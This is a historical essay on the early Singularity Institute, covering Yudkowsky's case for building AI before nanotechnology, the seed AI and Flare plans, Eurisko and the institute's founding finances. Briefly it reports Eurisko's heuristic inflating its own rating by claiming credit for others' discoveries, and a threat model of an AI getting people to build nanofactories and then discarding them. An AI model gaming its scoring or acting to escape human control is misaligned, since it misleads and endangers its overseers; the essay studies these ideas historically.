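The disagreement was about two probabilities, and nobody on the list had evidence for either. Let *g* be the chance that people do well if AI comes first, and *s* the chance that they do well if nanotechnology comes first. Someone who cares only about the outcome should want AI first whenever *g* is greater than *s*. Yudkowsky's remarks imply a *g* of about 50% and an *s* of perhaps 5%, which makes the decision easy even for someone terrified of AI. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving without an early AI, which implies a much higher *s*, though he favoured building one for other reasons. Den Otter mostly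 objected that Yudkowsky's estimate of *g* was too high.

### The plan's own example

Yudkowsky called the skill of choosing between possible futures "navigation" and illustrated it with two actions. Action A1 has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. For action A2, the chances are 20% and 45%. Navigating means working out the value of each action and choosing the one with the higher value.

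He didn't assign any values, and the answer depends on them. Say the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth −*d*, and anything else is worth 0. Then

A1 = 0.50 − 0.30*d*
A2 = 0.45 − 0.20*d*

and A2 is better only if *d* is more than 0.5, in other words if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. At exactly half, the two actions tie. If nanowar is as bad as the Singularity is good, the cautious action wins by 0.25 to 0.20.

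But setting everything else to 0 is questionable. "Everything else" covers the futures in which people are still alive and have not yet reached the Singularity, and it has a probability of 20% under A1 and 35% under A2. In the same post as the 30% estimate, Yudkowsky said he was sure that humanity would create a Singularity eventually if it survived, and that for this purpose he didn't care whether it came now or in ten thousand years. So those futures must be worth something. Their value can be written as *c*, the chance that the survivors get there later. If nanowar is counted as merely worthless (*d* = 0), which is the assumption most favourable to haste, A2 wins whenever 0.15*c* is more than 0.05, or when *c* is more than one in three.

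With his 30% as a rough value for *c*, A1 wins by 0.560 to 0.555. His rule for cases like this was that if small changes in the assumptions alter the advice, navigation is the wrong skill for making the decision. He also said he had never actually done the arithmetic, and that getting relative sizes right to within an order of magnitude had been enough.

The percentages in the example are made up, so it doesn't refute him, but it does show that his case for haste works only if waiting is very dangerous. If people who reach 2020 without a Singularity have a decent chance of also reaching 2050, slowing down to avoid a war is usually worth it.

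### Survival stations and other fallbacks

By the time he finished the plan, Yudkowsky thought the deadline might be closer to 2005, which he called "damned tenuous" for building a seed AI, so he included a section on what to do if nanotechnology came first. The first priority was to keep some fraction of humanity alive, most likely in a survival station in space. The station had to sustain life indefinitely, grow into an acceptably large culture, exist before military nanotechnology did, and be out of the line of fire. He put the survival of the species ahead of that of individuals, including himself, because he thought any surviving group would eventually write an AI.

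Yudkowsky had told den Otter that a refuge on Mars was impractical, and that the most anyone could hope for was a space colony able to support itself with nanotechnology. Brown had argued against the Mars plan, saying that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people to advance its technology. Nanotechnology might reduce those numbers, but then the stations would have to wait for it, and Yudkowsky expected military goo to be ready three months before spacecraft. To address this, he proposed "design-ahead", doing as much of the engineering as possible in advance. He suggested that in the short term the institute might pay for a paper on what a station would require.

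He thought another kind of design-ahead would be more effective. Researchers would write a crude seed AI now, too inefficient for any existing computer, and run it as soon as nanotechnology produced enormously faster ones. It would make up for its stupidity by searching through more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done against Garry Kasparov. If that failed, someone might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons and hope that the result was clever enough to help. In case the mere prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, he proposed an "Australian Backup Initiative", which would store what people knew about AI somewhere likely to survive, so that AI would have a better chance next time.

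### Other people's answers

Others who accepted that nanotechnology could be used for terrible weapons did not think AI was the answer. According to the journalist Ed Regis, whom Anissimov quotes, Drexler thought it crucial that one of the free democracies develop nanotechnology first. He reasoned that the first nation to have it would dominate the world and could build weapons against which no one else had a defence.

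In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy (2000) argued that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research altogether. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". He had felt calm about nanotechnology for a decade because physicists had told him that it wouldn't work soon. Then in the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread Drexler and found the proposed safeguards naive. He thought that destructive uses of nanotechnology, like those of nuclear technology, were far easier to create than constructive ones.

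Joy and Yudkowsky agreed about most of the facts, including roughly when nanotechnology would arrive. They disagreed about whether AI was part of the problem or the solution. Joy grouped intelligent robots with nanotechnology and genetic engineering because all three can copy themselves. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he also believed that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". Yudkowsky thought that AIs and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that "an AI can have a conscience".

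Yudkowsky opposed such bans for the reasons he gave in the *Principles*. In August 1999 he had said that he could only keep nanotechnology out of the hands of people he was able to influence, who were probably the least bad ones to have it. Joy's essay gives this some support, since he noted that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, which makes them much harder to shut down. But Joy also pointed out that American physicists started building the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one, and carried on after Germany surrendered. This should worry anyone who builds one dangerous thing to beat another.

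Nick Bostrom made the most careful case for Yudkowsky's ordering, superintelligence before nanotechnology, in his 2002 academic paper "Existential Risks". He wrote that superintelligence has its own dangers, but that people will have to face them at some point. If it comes early, it can reduce other risks by advising on policy and by speeding up nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences. In Yudkowsky's timetable, that period lasted nine months for ordinary goo and forever for military goo. Bostrom argued that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first.

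Unlike Yudkowsky in 1999, Bostrom cared what kind of superintelligence was built, and he counted a badly programmed one among the ways humanity could end. His ordering argument works if the risk from superintelligence is about the same whenever it arrives. If people can use extra years to learn how to build it safely, an early superintelligence is more dangerous than a late one. That added danger has to be weighed against the risk of nanotechnological war in the meantime, and the ordering argument doesn't include this comparison.

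### The assemblers that never came

All of these people took it for granted that assemblers were possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, said they were not. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley first objected that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they handled, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, as they do in enzymes.

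Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked Drexler to describe a chemistry as precise as an enzyme's that did without water, if he had one. Drexler answered by describing a factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He argued that controlling the positions of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and that very few reactions were likely to work reliably.

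Smalley did not prove that assemblers are impossible, and he had a motive for saying they were. Baum reported that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, and Drexler's own Foresight Institute attributed his denials to fears for government funding after Joy's essay. But Drexler did not produce the chemistry to show that assemblers would work. The institute's argument depended more on how soon assemblers could be built than on whether they were possible in principle, and the letters damage it on timing. In December 2003, already past Yudkowsky's earliest date for nanowar, Drexler, the field's leading advocate, was asking for an independent review of the concept and describing a long engineering effort that had yet to begin in earnest.

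As of December 2026, nobody has built an assembler. Yudkowsky had put a 95% chance on one arriving between 2002 and 2020. The twenty years Joy had predicted also ran out in 2020, and an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's site said that microscopic killing machines would "definitely become a risk by 2015–2020". The expected wait has stayed about the same. *Nanotechnology's spring*, in Works in Progress, still suggests that a decade or two of urgent work might transform industry. AI came first, which is the reverse of what the founders feared. A writer for the Foresight Institute had guessed this order in *Nanotech and AI*, with real AI about ten years off and real nanotechnology ten years after that.

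### The premise that Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky continued to take Drexler's machines seriously, which suggests that the institute did not change its mind simply because nanotechnology failed to appear. In a much later interview that Johannes Mayer quotes on LessWrong, he still referred people to Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*, to explain how an AI could get people to build it nanofactories and then stop needing the people. Nanotechnology, once the danger that AI would save us from, had become one of the tools that AI might use against us. A commenter in the forum thread *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"* guessed that Yudkowsky had stopped expecting humans to develop it soon, which may well be true.

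In August 1999, Yudkowsky wondered whether he was being as naive about AI as he thought Zyvex was about weapons, and whether any technology that could save the world could also blow it up two years earlier. He hoped that AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that nobody would have time to misuse it. A jump that fast would keep people from turning an AI into a weapon, but it wouldn't protect against an AI with bad goals of its own.

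Within a few years of the founding, Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would by default destroy humanity. In a later post to the SL4 list, he also took back his claim that no one can predict what a superhuman mind will do. He wrote that he used to say this when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him, and that if he ever set a Friendly AI in motion, it would be because he had made a very strong prediction about it. For any AI whose designers couldn't make such a prediction, *g* had fallen from 50% to almost nothing. Once *g* is lower than *s*, the argument for getting AI first becomes an argument for getting it last, even if nanotechnology is as dangerous as he thought in 1999.

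The reasoning about arms races also lasted longer than the deadline. Shulman (2011), of the Singularity Institute, proposed using scholarship on nuclear weapons to study a race to build superhuman AI. He noted that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so states might pursue even very dangerous research in the hope of getting ahead.

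## Seed AI and the plan to build it

To build AI before nanotechnology arrived, a small group needed a machine that would do most of the work of building itself. A seed AI starts out less intelligent than a person, but it can understand and rewrite its own design, and it uses each gain in intelligence to make the next. In September 1998, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, alternatively titled "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", a half-finished guide to building a seed AI (Yudkowsky, 1998).

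He rewrote the guide several times over the next few years. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gave the fullest account of how such a machine would improve itself.

### The feedback loop

The process he had in mind goes like this:

1. Programmers build an AI with some general intelligence, however feeble.
2. The AI improves a small part of itself, using a simple measure of success that the programmers supply.
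3. The quality of that part now depends on the AI as well as on the programmers. If anything later makes the AI more capable, it can go back and improve the part again.
4. The AI takes over more of its own parts, so each gain in ability has more places to spread.
5. At some point, one set of improvements makes the AI clever enough to see another set that it couldn't see before, and those reveal yet another. Progress then continues without the programmers.

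Human knowledge also helps people learn more, but their brains have stayed much the same for fifty thousand years. A seed AI would improve the system that does the learning as well. Yudkowsky concluded that the history of human culture can't show how fast a seed AI would develop. Its progress might be slower than exponential early on and faster than exponential later.

Self-improvement might also stall. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs to run faster. Running it on its own code makes it faster, but it still applies the same optimizations, so a second run achieves nothing more. A program that searches through possible designs can do somewhat better, but Yudkowsky expected it to need exponentially more computing power for each further step, and the kinds of improvement it could find would still be limited.

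He compared the question to asking whether one falling domino knocks over two or three others or the whole row. He gave no numbers, but simple ones make the point. Suppose each improvement lets the AI make further improvements worth *k* times as much. The total is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is less than 1. With *k* at 0.5, the AI ends up with twice the original improvement and stops. With *k* at 0.9, it gets ten times as much. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

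Hanson's 1996 objection was that the difficulty of getting smarter might grow faster than the AI's intelligence, which would mean that *k* falls below 1 at some point. Yudkowsky had no proof that it wouldn't, and he wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. But he argued that progress was unlikely to stop at the human level. People are only the first species clever enough to produce computer scientists, so it would be a strange coincidence if a limit on all possible minds lay exactly there. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI that reached human intelligence would stay there for long, but it doesn't show that anyone could get an AI that far.

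Yudkowsky had several reasons to think that *k* might be high. Chips perform billions of steps a second, whereas neurons fire about two hundred times a second. A project with an impressive result could raise money to give its AI hundreds of times more hardware, which nobody can do for a brain. Above all, the AI could have a sense for computer code, as people have a sense of sight. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. With a "codic cortex", an AI might program better than its makers while still being much less intelligent than them overall.

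Yudkowsky acknowledged that none of this helped with the first step. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The programmers still had to give the machine some general intelligence first, and nobody knew how to do that.

### Lenat's Eurisko

Yudkowsky thought that one existing program, Eurisko, had come close. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, had earlier written AM, which explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases". AM stopped producing good ideas when it reached concepts that its heuristics didn't suit. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it reasoned about, so it could apply them to each other, changing some, inventing new ones and rating them by results.

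Eurisko's most famous success was in a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had it fight simulated battles every night and reviewed the results in the mornings. It produced a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, which won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a different Eurisko design. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%. He also used Eurisko to design three-dimensional circuits for computer chips.

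Lenat also reported a failure in which one heuristic rose almost to the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best example of a seed AI, "or, for that matter, of any AI". He judged programs by whether they had done at least one thing that no person had done before. He also thought Eurisko was the only program whose designer had tried to build a whole mind rather than one aspect of thinking. He found this comforting because, by his reckoning, there had been only one real attempt, which "did pretty well", so the field's long record of failure didn't count against him.

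Yudkowsky's early view of Eurisko was too generous. Lenat, the one person who had built something like a seed AI, concluded that self-modifying heuristics weren't enough. He decided that programs like Eurisko lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down millions of everyday facts by hand. By 2002 Yudkowsky was more guarded, conceding that the results of AM and Eurisko were controversial and perhaps "mildly exaggerated". He still found it odd that nobody had reused the ideas, and guessed that this was because the design was complicated and Lenat had not released the code. Without the code, outsiders could not check how much of the work Eurisko had done and how much Lenat had.

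### The plan of January 2000

Yudkowsky designed the plan by working backwards from Elisson, the finished AI. In June 1999 a member of the Extropians list asked whether he had started to build it. Yudkowsky answered that he first had to make sure there would be enough computing power to run it and enough programmers to write it. He believed that no single project could afford the work, so he planned to get the software industry to do most of it for its own reasons. He announced the plan on New Year's Day 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), describing it as a way to start an AI industry with open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and improve.

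The first product would be a programming language called Flare. It would represent both programs and data in XML, a format that organises information under nested labels, much as HTML does for web pages. XML appealed because anyone can attach a note to any item without disturbing the rest. For example, a programmer could mark a number as a price in dollars, and code not written to handle such marks would still work. Yudkowsky called this "annotative" programming. He thought people also reason by noting facts about things, and that an AI would need to make such notes about its own code. He had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and he confessed to "aggravated vaporware".

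Yudkowsky could write early AI prototypes in Python, so the Flare programming language wasn't essential at first. He still wanted to put the first money into Flare because he expected programmers to understand it easily and volunteers to contribute quickly. He also thought the institute needed an early success to be more than another AI project with one or two researchers.

Aicore, the AI itself, would also be open source. It would provide general skills such as planning, learning and tracing causes, and programmers would add "domdules", or domain modules, for particular subjects. Each domdule would represent things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how they served a purpose, and invent new designs. With a domdule for a company's cash flow, for example, an AI that had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere could learn with a little practice to look for them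 in the accounts. In the first version, "Chrystalyn", people would write nearly all of this by hand. Chrystalyn would not be able to redesign itself, though Yudkowsky wanted it to match Eurisko's ability to improve its own heuristics.

He wanted to sell Aicore as a way to make software cheaper, not as a replacement for human experts, a promise that had ruined earlier AI companies. He wrote that information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, and that an AI that found bugs and helped write programs would pay for itself. Companies would then write domdules for their own purposes. Their AIs would trade useful heuristics through a "Planetary AI Pool", although he worried that the pool might produce all its interesting results in the first two days.

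Yudkowsky planned for the AIs to become a self-optimizing compiler once they understood programs well enough, an idea he credited to another list member, Dan Clemmensen. Such a system could translate any program, even raw processor instructions, into Flare and then back into fast machine code. It could do the same to itself, so it would be able to understand every part of its own program. Yudkowsky didn't think this would be enough for a Singularity, because he expected the result to be a highly optimized version of the same AI, with no new ideas.

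The last stage was Project Elisson. Researchers would take the best version of Aicore, undo the shortcuts, and explain every part of the design and the reasoning behind it to the AI, in a form it could manipulate. When the AI began to show flashes of real creativity, they would "quietly" rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars. An earlier draft had Elisson running on computers all over the Internet, but Yudkowsky dropped that because it would give governments an obvious target. Once the AI was past human level, he expected it to develop nanotechnology in about two days, using a small laboratory in the institute's basement.

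The early steps were reasonable as a business plan, since programmers wanted better tools and Linux had shown that volunteers could build serious software. The later steps all depended on a guess that a product useful for debugging accounting software would have the same basic components as a mind. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in succeeding. He thought that if AI spread through the whole economy before the Singularity, the results could be nearly as bad as those of nanotechnology, but he declined to explain how in public.

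Adrian Tymes, a member of the Extropians list, objected in 2001 that the plan credited Flare with solving problems though nobody had seen Flare's specifications. Brian Atkins replied that only documents on the institute's own site were reliably up to date. His reply was fair, since the institute had by then set aside most of the plan, but it didn't answer the objection.

### A small team instead of an industry

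The change began before the institute existed. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, which announced the version he had rushed out for the Foresight gathering on 18 May. According to Timelines Wiki, he marked the outdated parts of the plan on 1 September, partly because the new version had changed the strategy. He published version 2.2 six days later.

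Yudkowsky now thought that a seed AI might need far fewer resources. The institute would skip the industry and keep the code to itself. A private team would take a single seed AI through three stages, in place of the whole sequence of Flares and Aicores. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

In January 2001 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that he had once pictured the whole human race joining its computers together to create the seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence from 10¹⁷ operations a second by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand, which would put the new figure at around 10¹³ or 10¹⁴.

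The cut rested on an argument about slow neurons. A processor as slow as a neuron would need enormous parallel power just to run a spreadsheet, even though a spreadsheet isn't a demanding program. He argued that the brain likewise uses most of its parallel power to do in one step what a fast computer could do in a sequence of steps that each take little computing power.

Samantha Atkins, a list member but not a founder, asked for a write-up, evidence and preferably peer review. Yudkowsky told her to write it up herself if she liked the idea. He said his only responsibility was to make his best guess from the best argument he knew. The argument may be partly right, but it can't support such a large reduction without measuring how much of the brain's work is of this kind. A person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only a hundred neural steps in a row, so much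 of the work must happen in parallel, and a computer has to do that work somehow.

Atkins also had a broader complaint, that she saw extravagant claims for one of the grandest projects of all time but no development plan, staff or funding. "Where is the beef?" she asked. Yudkowsky answered that he had said only that he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had written it all down. He said the institute would first get its tax exemption. He would then make the design detailed enough for engineers to work from, and the institute would raise money and find and hire the engineers.

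The Singularity Institute received its tax exemption in April 2001. In the announcement, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Singularity Institute said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI more intelligent than humans.

### The mind they meant to build

The guide became "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001, and Yudkowsky condensed its ideas into the *Levels* paper the following year. He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain motion. He thought a mind was more like a body, with many different organs that can't work alone.

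He proposed to build five levels, each on top of the one before:

- **Code**, the ordinary programming at the bottom.
- **Sensory modalities**, which would let the AI perceive and imagine things. They might include the sense for code.
- **Concepts**, which it would abstract from its experience. The concept "triangular", for example, can change an imagined light bulb into a triangular one.
- **Thoughts**, which combine concepts.
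- **Deliberation**, in which one thought leads to another until the AI solves a problem or settles on an action.

Evolution made the lower levels extremely complicated before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to include crude versions of all five levels from the start, so that they would form "a complete but imbecilic mind". Even a stupid mind could help improve its own parts, and the feedback loop would begin there.

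The paper also shows how far he had moved from the plan, in which the self-optimizing compiler had been one of the key steps towards the Singularity. In 2002 he called optimizing compilers an obvious but tiny step, because they make a program faster without improving its design.

### Flare

Flare lasted longer than the rest of the plan. *PROJ: Flare*, a notice of 16 July 2001, said that the project had not started but offered programmers preliminary material to read. Eight days later Yudkowsky (2001), in *Fwd: flare announcement*, reported its formal launch under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin. The overview by the Singularity Institute (2001) specified that Myshkin answered only to the board, not to any individual at the institute. His team hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The institute already doubted that Flare would be ready in time for the AI, and expected to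 write "pseudo-Flare programs in Python" for the prototype.

The Singularity Institute was confident in the Flare programming language. Its *Goals of Flare* (2001) opens under the heading "Earth needs Flare" and predicts that people will use Flare to solve problems that no other language can realistically handle.

Programmers asked why the institute didn't use Lisp, a language that AI researchers had favoured for decades and in which programs can already rewrite programs. Yudkowsky argued in *Flare vs LISP*, on the SL4 list, that existing languages had no proper system for notes. In Perl and Python, for instance, a programmer could attach notes only to some objects. Even then, another program might overwrite the note, and no standard defined its meaning for other programs. When people questioned the choice of XML in July, Yudkowsky said that he cared about the underlying tree structure, to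 which anyone could add information, and not about the angle brackets. Programmers would write in a more readable notation called FlareSpeak.

The most detailed criticism came from outside the movement. In August, Conley (2001), in *Representing code as XML*, asked a Lisp newsgroup whether Flare might make AI easier. Kaz Kylheku replied that the computer could turn FlareSpeak into XML, but once a program had altered the XML, there might be no way to turn it back. In Lisp, the text people type closely matches the structure the computer manipulates, so even a nonsensical result can be printed and read. Another member, Erik Naggum, thought most new languages came from people who had never learned Lisp properly and didn't know they could extend it.

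Kylheku's point was serious, because the institute wanted Flare so that an AI could rewrite its own code while people followed what it was doing. Yudkowsky's reply about tree structures doesn't answer it. He was right that notes are more useful when every program handles them the same way, but a Lisp programmer could have written a library of conventions for that much faster than anyone could create a language.

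The Flare Project listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky in charge of specifications and architecture. Its surviving output is mostly documents: overviews, a description of FlareSpeak, a collection of programming idioms, and a long list of proposed features. The institute acquired flare.org in December 2001 and officially cancelled the project in 2003, according to Timelines Wiki.

### Why nobody coded a seed AI

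In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote at the end of the *Levels* paper that he intended to try building a mind "as soon as my host organization finds funding".

The first steps didn't need much money, though it would have helped. In the plan, Yudkowsky estimated that he could think through the basic design of Aicore in a few months, then write "SimpleMind", a skeleton AI in Python, in perhaps another month or two. Even with other duties, he expected to have a complete basic architecture within a year. One programmer could have done this work with free software, but nothing of the kind appeared.

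The more basic problem was that he didn't know what to write. He admitted that the *Levels* paper gave "a descriptive rather than a constructive account" of intelligence. An engineer could learn from it that a mind needs concepts, and what concepts should do, but not how to program them. Samantha Atkins had noticed the same gap in January 2001, when a design detailed enough for engineers was still on his list.

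A few good engineers probably would not have closed the gap either. The AI systems that eventually learned to program well are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks as "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent, and he expected to write most of a mind's structure by hand. He was right that AI would be good at programming and that this would matter for its further development, but wrong about how people would build it.

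By 2003 Yudkowsky had also come to think it dangerous to start writing the code before he knew how to make the AI friendly. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an encyclopedia article, attributes the end of an earlier effort, apparently Flare, to the growing focus on that problem. This is a weak source, though the timing fits. The institute still intended to build an AI, however. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality.

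## Founding, money, staff and volunteers, 2000 to 2003

When Yudkowsky went looking for programmers in April 2003, he was the institute's only paid researcher. Five months earlier, it had lost the donors who paid him. *The Plan to Singularity* shows that he had hoped for something much bigger. A large part of it is about how to fund and run a "Singularity Institute".

### What the plan asked for

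Yudkowsky wanted to start a nonprofit rather than a company. He gave a start-up a 90% chance of failure, and thought that by the time a successful one went public, the planet would probably be gone. He also expected investors to insist on keeping the code private, which would give him ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. Nor was he seeking a profit. He wrote that "we're trying to bring about the end of the human condition", and doubted that any investor would accept this, whatever the likely return. The institute gave up on open source within months, so his objection to private code no longer applied, but it remained a nonprofit.

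A charity could also apply for grants from private foundations, which he thought might be the best source of money at first. He hoped to make the Singularity the favourite cause of Silicon Valley's millionaires later on. He didn't count on small donors, because even charities that seek them out typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors.

He expected the institute to grow in stages, each beginning whenever the money turned up:

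| Stage | Money | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work, a board, and the right to apply for grants |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | Two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on the AI |
| Mid-term | About $10 million | Development teams, writers, conventions, central offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | The final AI project, supporting research, mass publicity, a small nanotechnology laboratory |

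Yudkowsky warned that even the order of magnitude of these figures was a guess. His main comparison was the Foresight Institute, which had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff in 1999. For the first two developers, he wanted about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. With only about $30,000, he would still "launch" the effort and hope that it attracted more money. If it didn't, the work would go back to part-time.

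The institute would also need someone to run it. Yudkowsky called this person the "founder", who would file tax returns, phone foundations, meet donors, give interviews, manage projects and write websites. Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to do this himself, even at the beginning. He saw his own job as building the AI, and he thought he lacked the well-known personality traits of people who start organisations. He argued that the ability to run a foundation was common enough that he could find someone better at it. He invited candidates to get in touch, even imperfect ones.

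He worried about the board of directors as well. In his "nightmare scenario", the AI is almost ready to run, and the board consists of funders who thought the Singularity sounded cool but never came to terms with it. They lose their nerve or start meddling with the design. He wanted the engineers to make the final decisions, and proposed to protect them with the right to quit. The code would be open, and their contracts would let them leave together and take the institute's contact lists. He also wanted to publish the accounts and everyone's salary, partly so that a breakaway group could copy the organisation and partly to gain donors' trust.

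### Incorporation and the first board

Sources agree that the institute was founded in July 2000 but differ on the day. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, gives 22 July, and Timelines Wiki gives 27 July. Judging only by the calendar, the 27th is more likely to be the date of legal incorporation, because it was a Thursday, while the 22nd was a Saturday, when a state office is unlikely to have registered anything. The founders may have signed the papers or agreed to go ahead on the 22nd. The Articles of Incorporation should give the exact date of incorporation.

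The Wikipedia article also names only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. Timelines Wiki adds Sabine Atkins, and she deserves the credit. By mid-September, she and Brian Atkins were both signing their messages as directors, and Yudkowsky was also on the board.

Having the Atkinses on the board solved a problem that had bothered Yudkowsky in the plan. He had read that the law limits how many of a charity's directors may also be its employees. California, for example, allows no more than 49%. He could think of only two people he wanted on the board, himself included, and he expected the institute to employ both. The Atkinses gave money and apparently drew no pay, so only one of the three directors was paid.

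But the Atkinses were also the main funders, and funders now had a majority on the board. Under the plan, engineers could respond to a bad board by leaving with the code, which made little sense for a private project with one researcher. The institute relied instead on trust among three friends, which seems to have lasted. Yudkowsky had expected that funders might become afraid of rushing towards the Singularity, but within a few years he was the one objecting to it.

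They set up the institute in Atlanta, where it stayed until early 2005. It had little physical presence. Yudkowsky lived rent-free on the Atkinses' property, and nearly everyone else took part over the Internet. This part matched the plan, in which he had expected a small institute to manage without a central location.

Nobody came forward to be the "founder" Yudkowsky had described, so he did some of the work himself. Within two weeks of the incorporation he was phoning Georgia's charity regulators, who didn't call back, and asking the Extropians about tax forms. Brian Atkins answered questions about the institute in public. In September he told Natasha Vita-More that John Smart, who ran the site singularitywatch.com, was already studying the Singularity and spreading the idea, and would eventually hold conferences. That left the institute free to concentrate on building the AI, though by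 2006 it was holding its own conferences.

### Why full-time people should be paid

Yudkowsky was the only person the institute paid in these years, and he had argued beforehand that someone in his position should be paid. He wrote in the plan that much nonprofit work exists to ease people's consciences, with the rich giving money and joining boards, the middle class giving their time, and salaried staff not getting full moral credit. He rejected this tradition. Factories and farms keep humanity alive, but he saw little point in staying in the game forever unless somebody was trying to win it. He therefore considered building an AI as real a job as running a factory, and thought people who did it full-time should be paid staff.

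He supported this with an economic argument. Suppose that 100 million workers support 100 million people, and then technology improves until 90 million workers are enough. Society can do four things with the spare 10 million:

1. Everyone can live better, though he thought economies were slow to adjust in this way.
2. The 10 million can lose their jobs and starve, after which 81 million workers are enough to support the remaining 90 million, and so on.
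3. They can work on a common quest, such as space travel or building an AI.
4. They can do paperwork.

Yudkowsky thought that modern America did some of each but mostly the fourth, and he favoured a mixture of the first and third. The argument shows that a rich society can afford to pay people to build an AI, but it applies equally well to any other quest and gives no particular person a reason to fund this one.

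His practical argument, which was better, was that asking people to make painful sacrifices uses up their willpower in place of money and leaves an institute with nothing in reserve when something goes wrong. He called a plan solid if it needed about 50% of what people could give, a "shoestring operation" if it needed 90%, and unworkable if it needed 100%. He made exceptions for people rich enough to do as they liked and for those who gave only a little time, and he accepted unpaid full-time work as a last resort.

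In August 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) reported in *Research Fellowship rules?* that several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees if it could. The alternatives were to make him a contractor or give him a fellowship. He chose the fellowship, at least until there was a project with several programmers, and asked whether he had to work out his own taxes. Another list member cautioned him that the tax authorities look at the substance of such an arrangement, not its label. Yudkowsky replied that he had looked into the differences and that "fellowship" was the most accurate description. By September he was signing as "Research Fellow".

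### The tax exemption and the first accounts

At first the institute could not legally solicit donations, because it had not registered as a charity in Georgia. It also had no tax exemption yet. Early in August 2000, Brian Atkins suggested on the Extropians list that people who preferred superintelligence to defences against nanotechnological weapons should donate accordingly. He added that he gave to both the Singularity Institute and the Foresight Institute, to hedge his bets. Yudkowsky quickly added a legal disclaimer. Michael Lorrey quoted the exchange in a reply on 7 August.

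The exemption came through eight months later. On 8 April 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the institute was now a public charity and would accept tax-deductible gifts by cheque or PayPal. The Foresight Institute (2001) passed the news on to its readers in a version of the notice that also listed credit cards. That version described the institute's current work, which one researcher could do, as analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

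The institute's tax returns are the best evidence for what it raised, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists one for every year since 2000. A prospective donor reviewed those from 2002 onwards in *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post, and found that the institute took in more than it spent every year until 2008. From 2002 to 2004 it filed Form 990-EZ, a short return then open only to charities with gross receipts below $100,000 a year and assets below $250,000. So in 2002 and 2003 its income and spending were each under $100,000 a year.

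The Wikipedia article in *Yudkowsky* says that funding had doubled every year from the founding to the end of 2002. If so, the institute received less than $50,000 in 2001 and less than $25,000 in 2000. The most it can have raised by the end of 2002 is then

$25,000 + $50,000 + $100,000 = $175,000,

compared with the $300,000 that Yudkowsky had wanted for three years. The true figure may be well below this. The doubling also sounds more impressive than it was, because the first "year" lasted only five months and came before the tax exemption. Steady monthly giving would have more than doubled the total in 2001.

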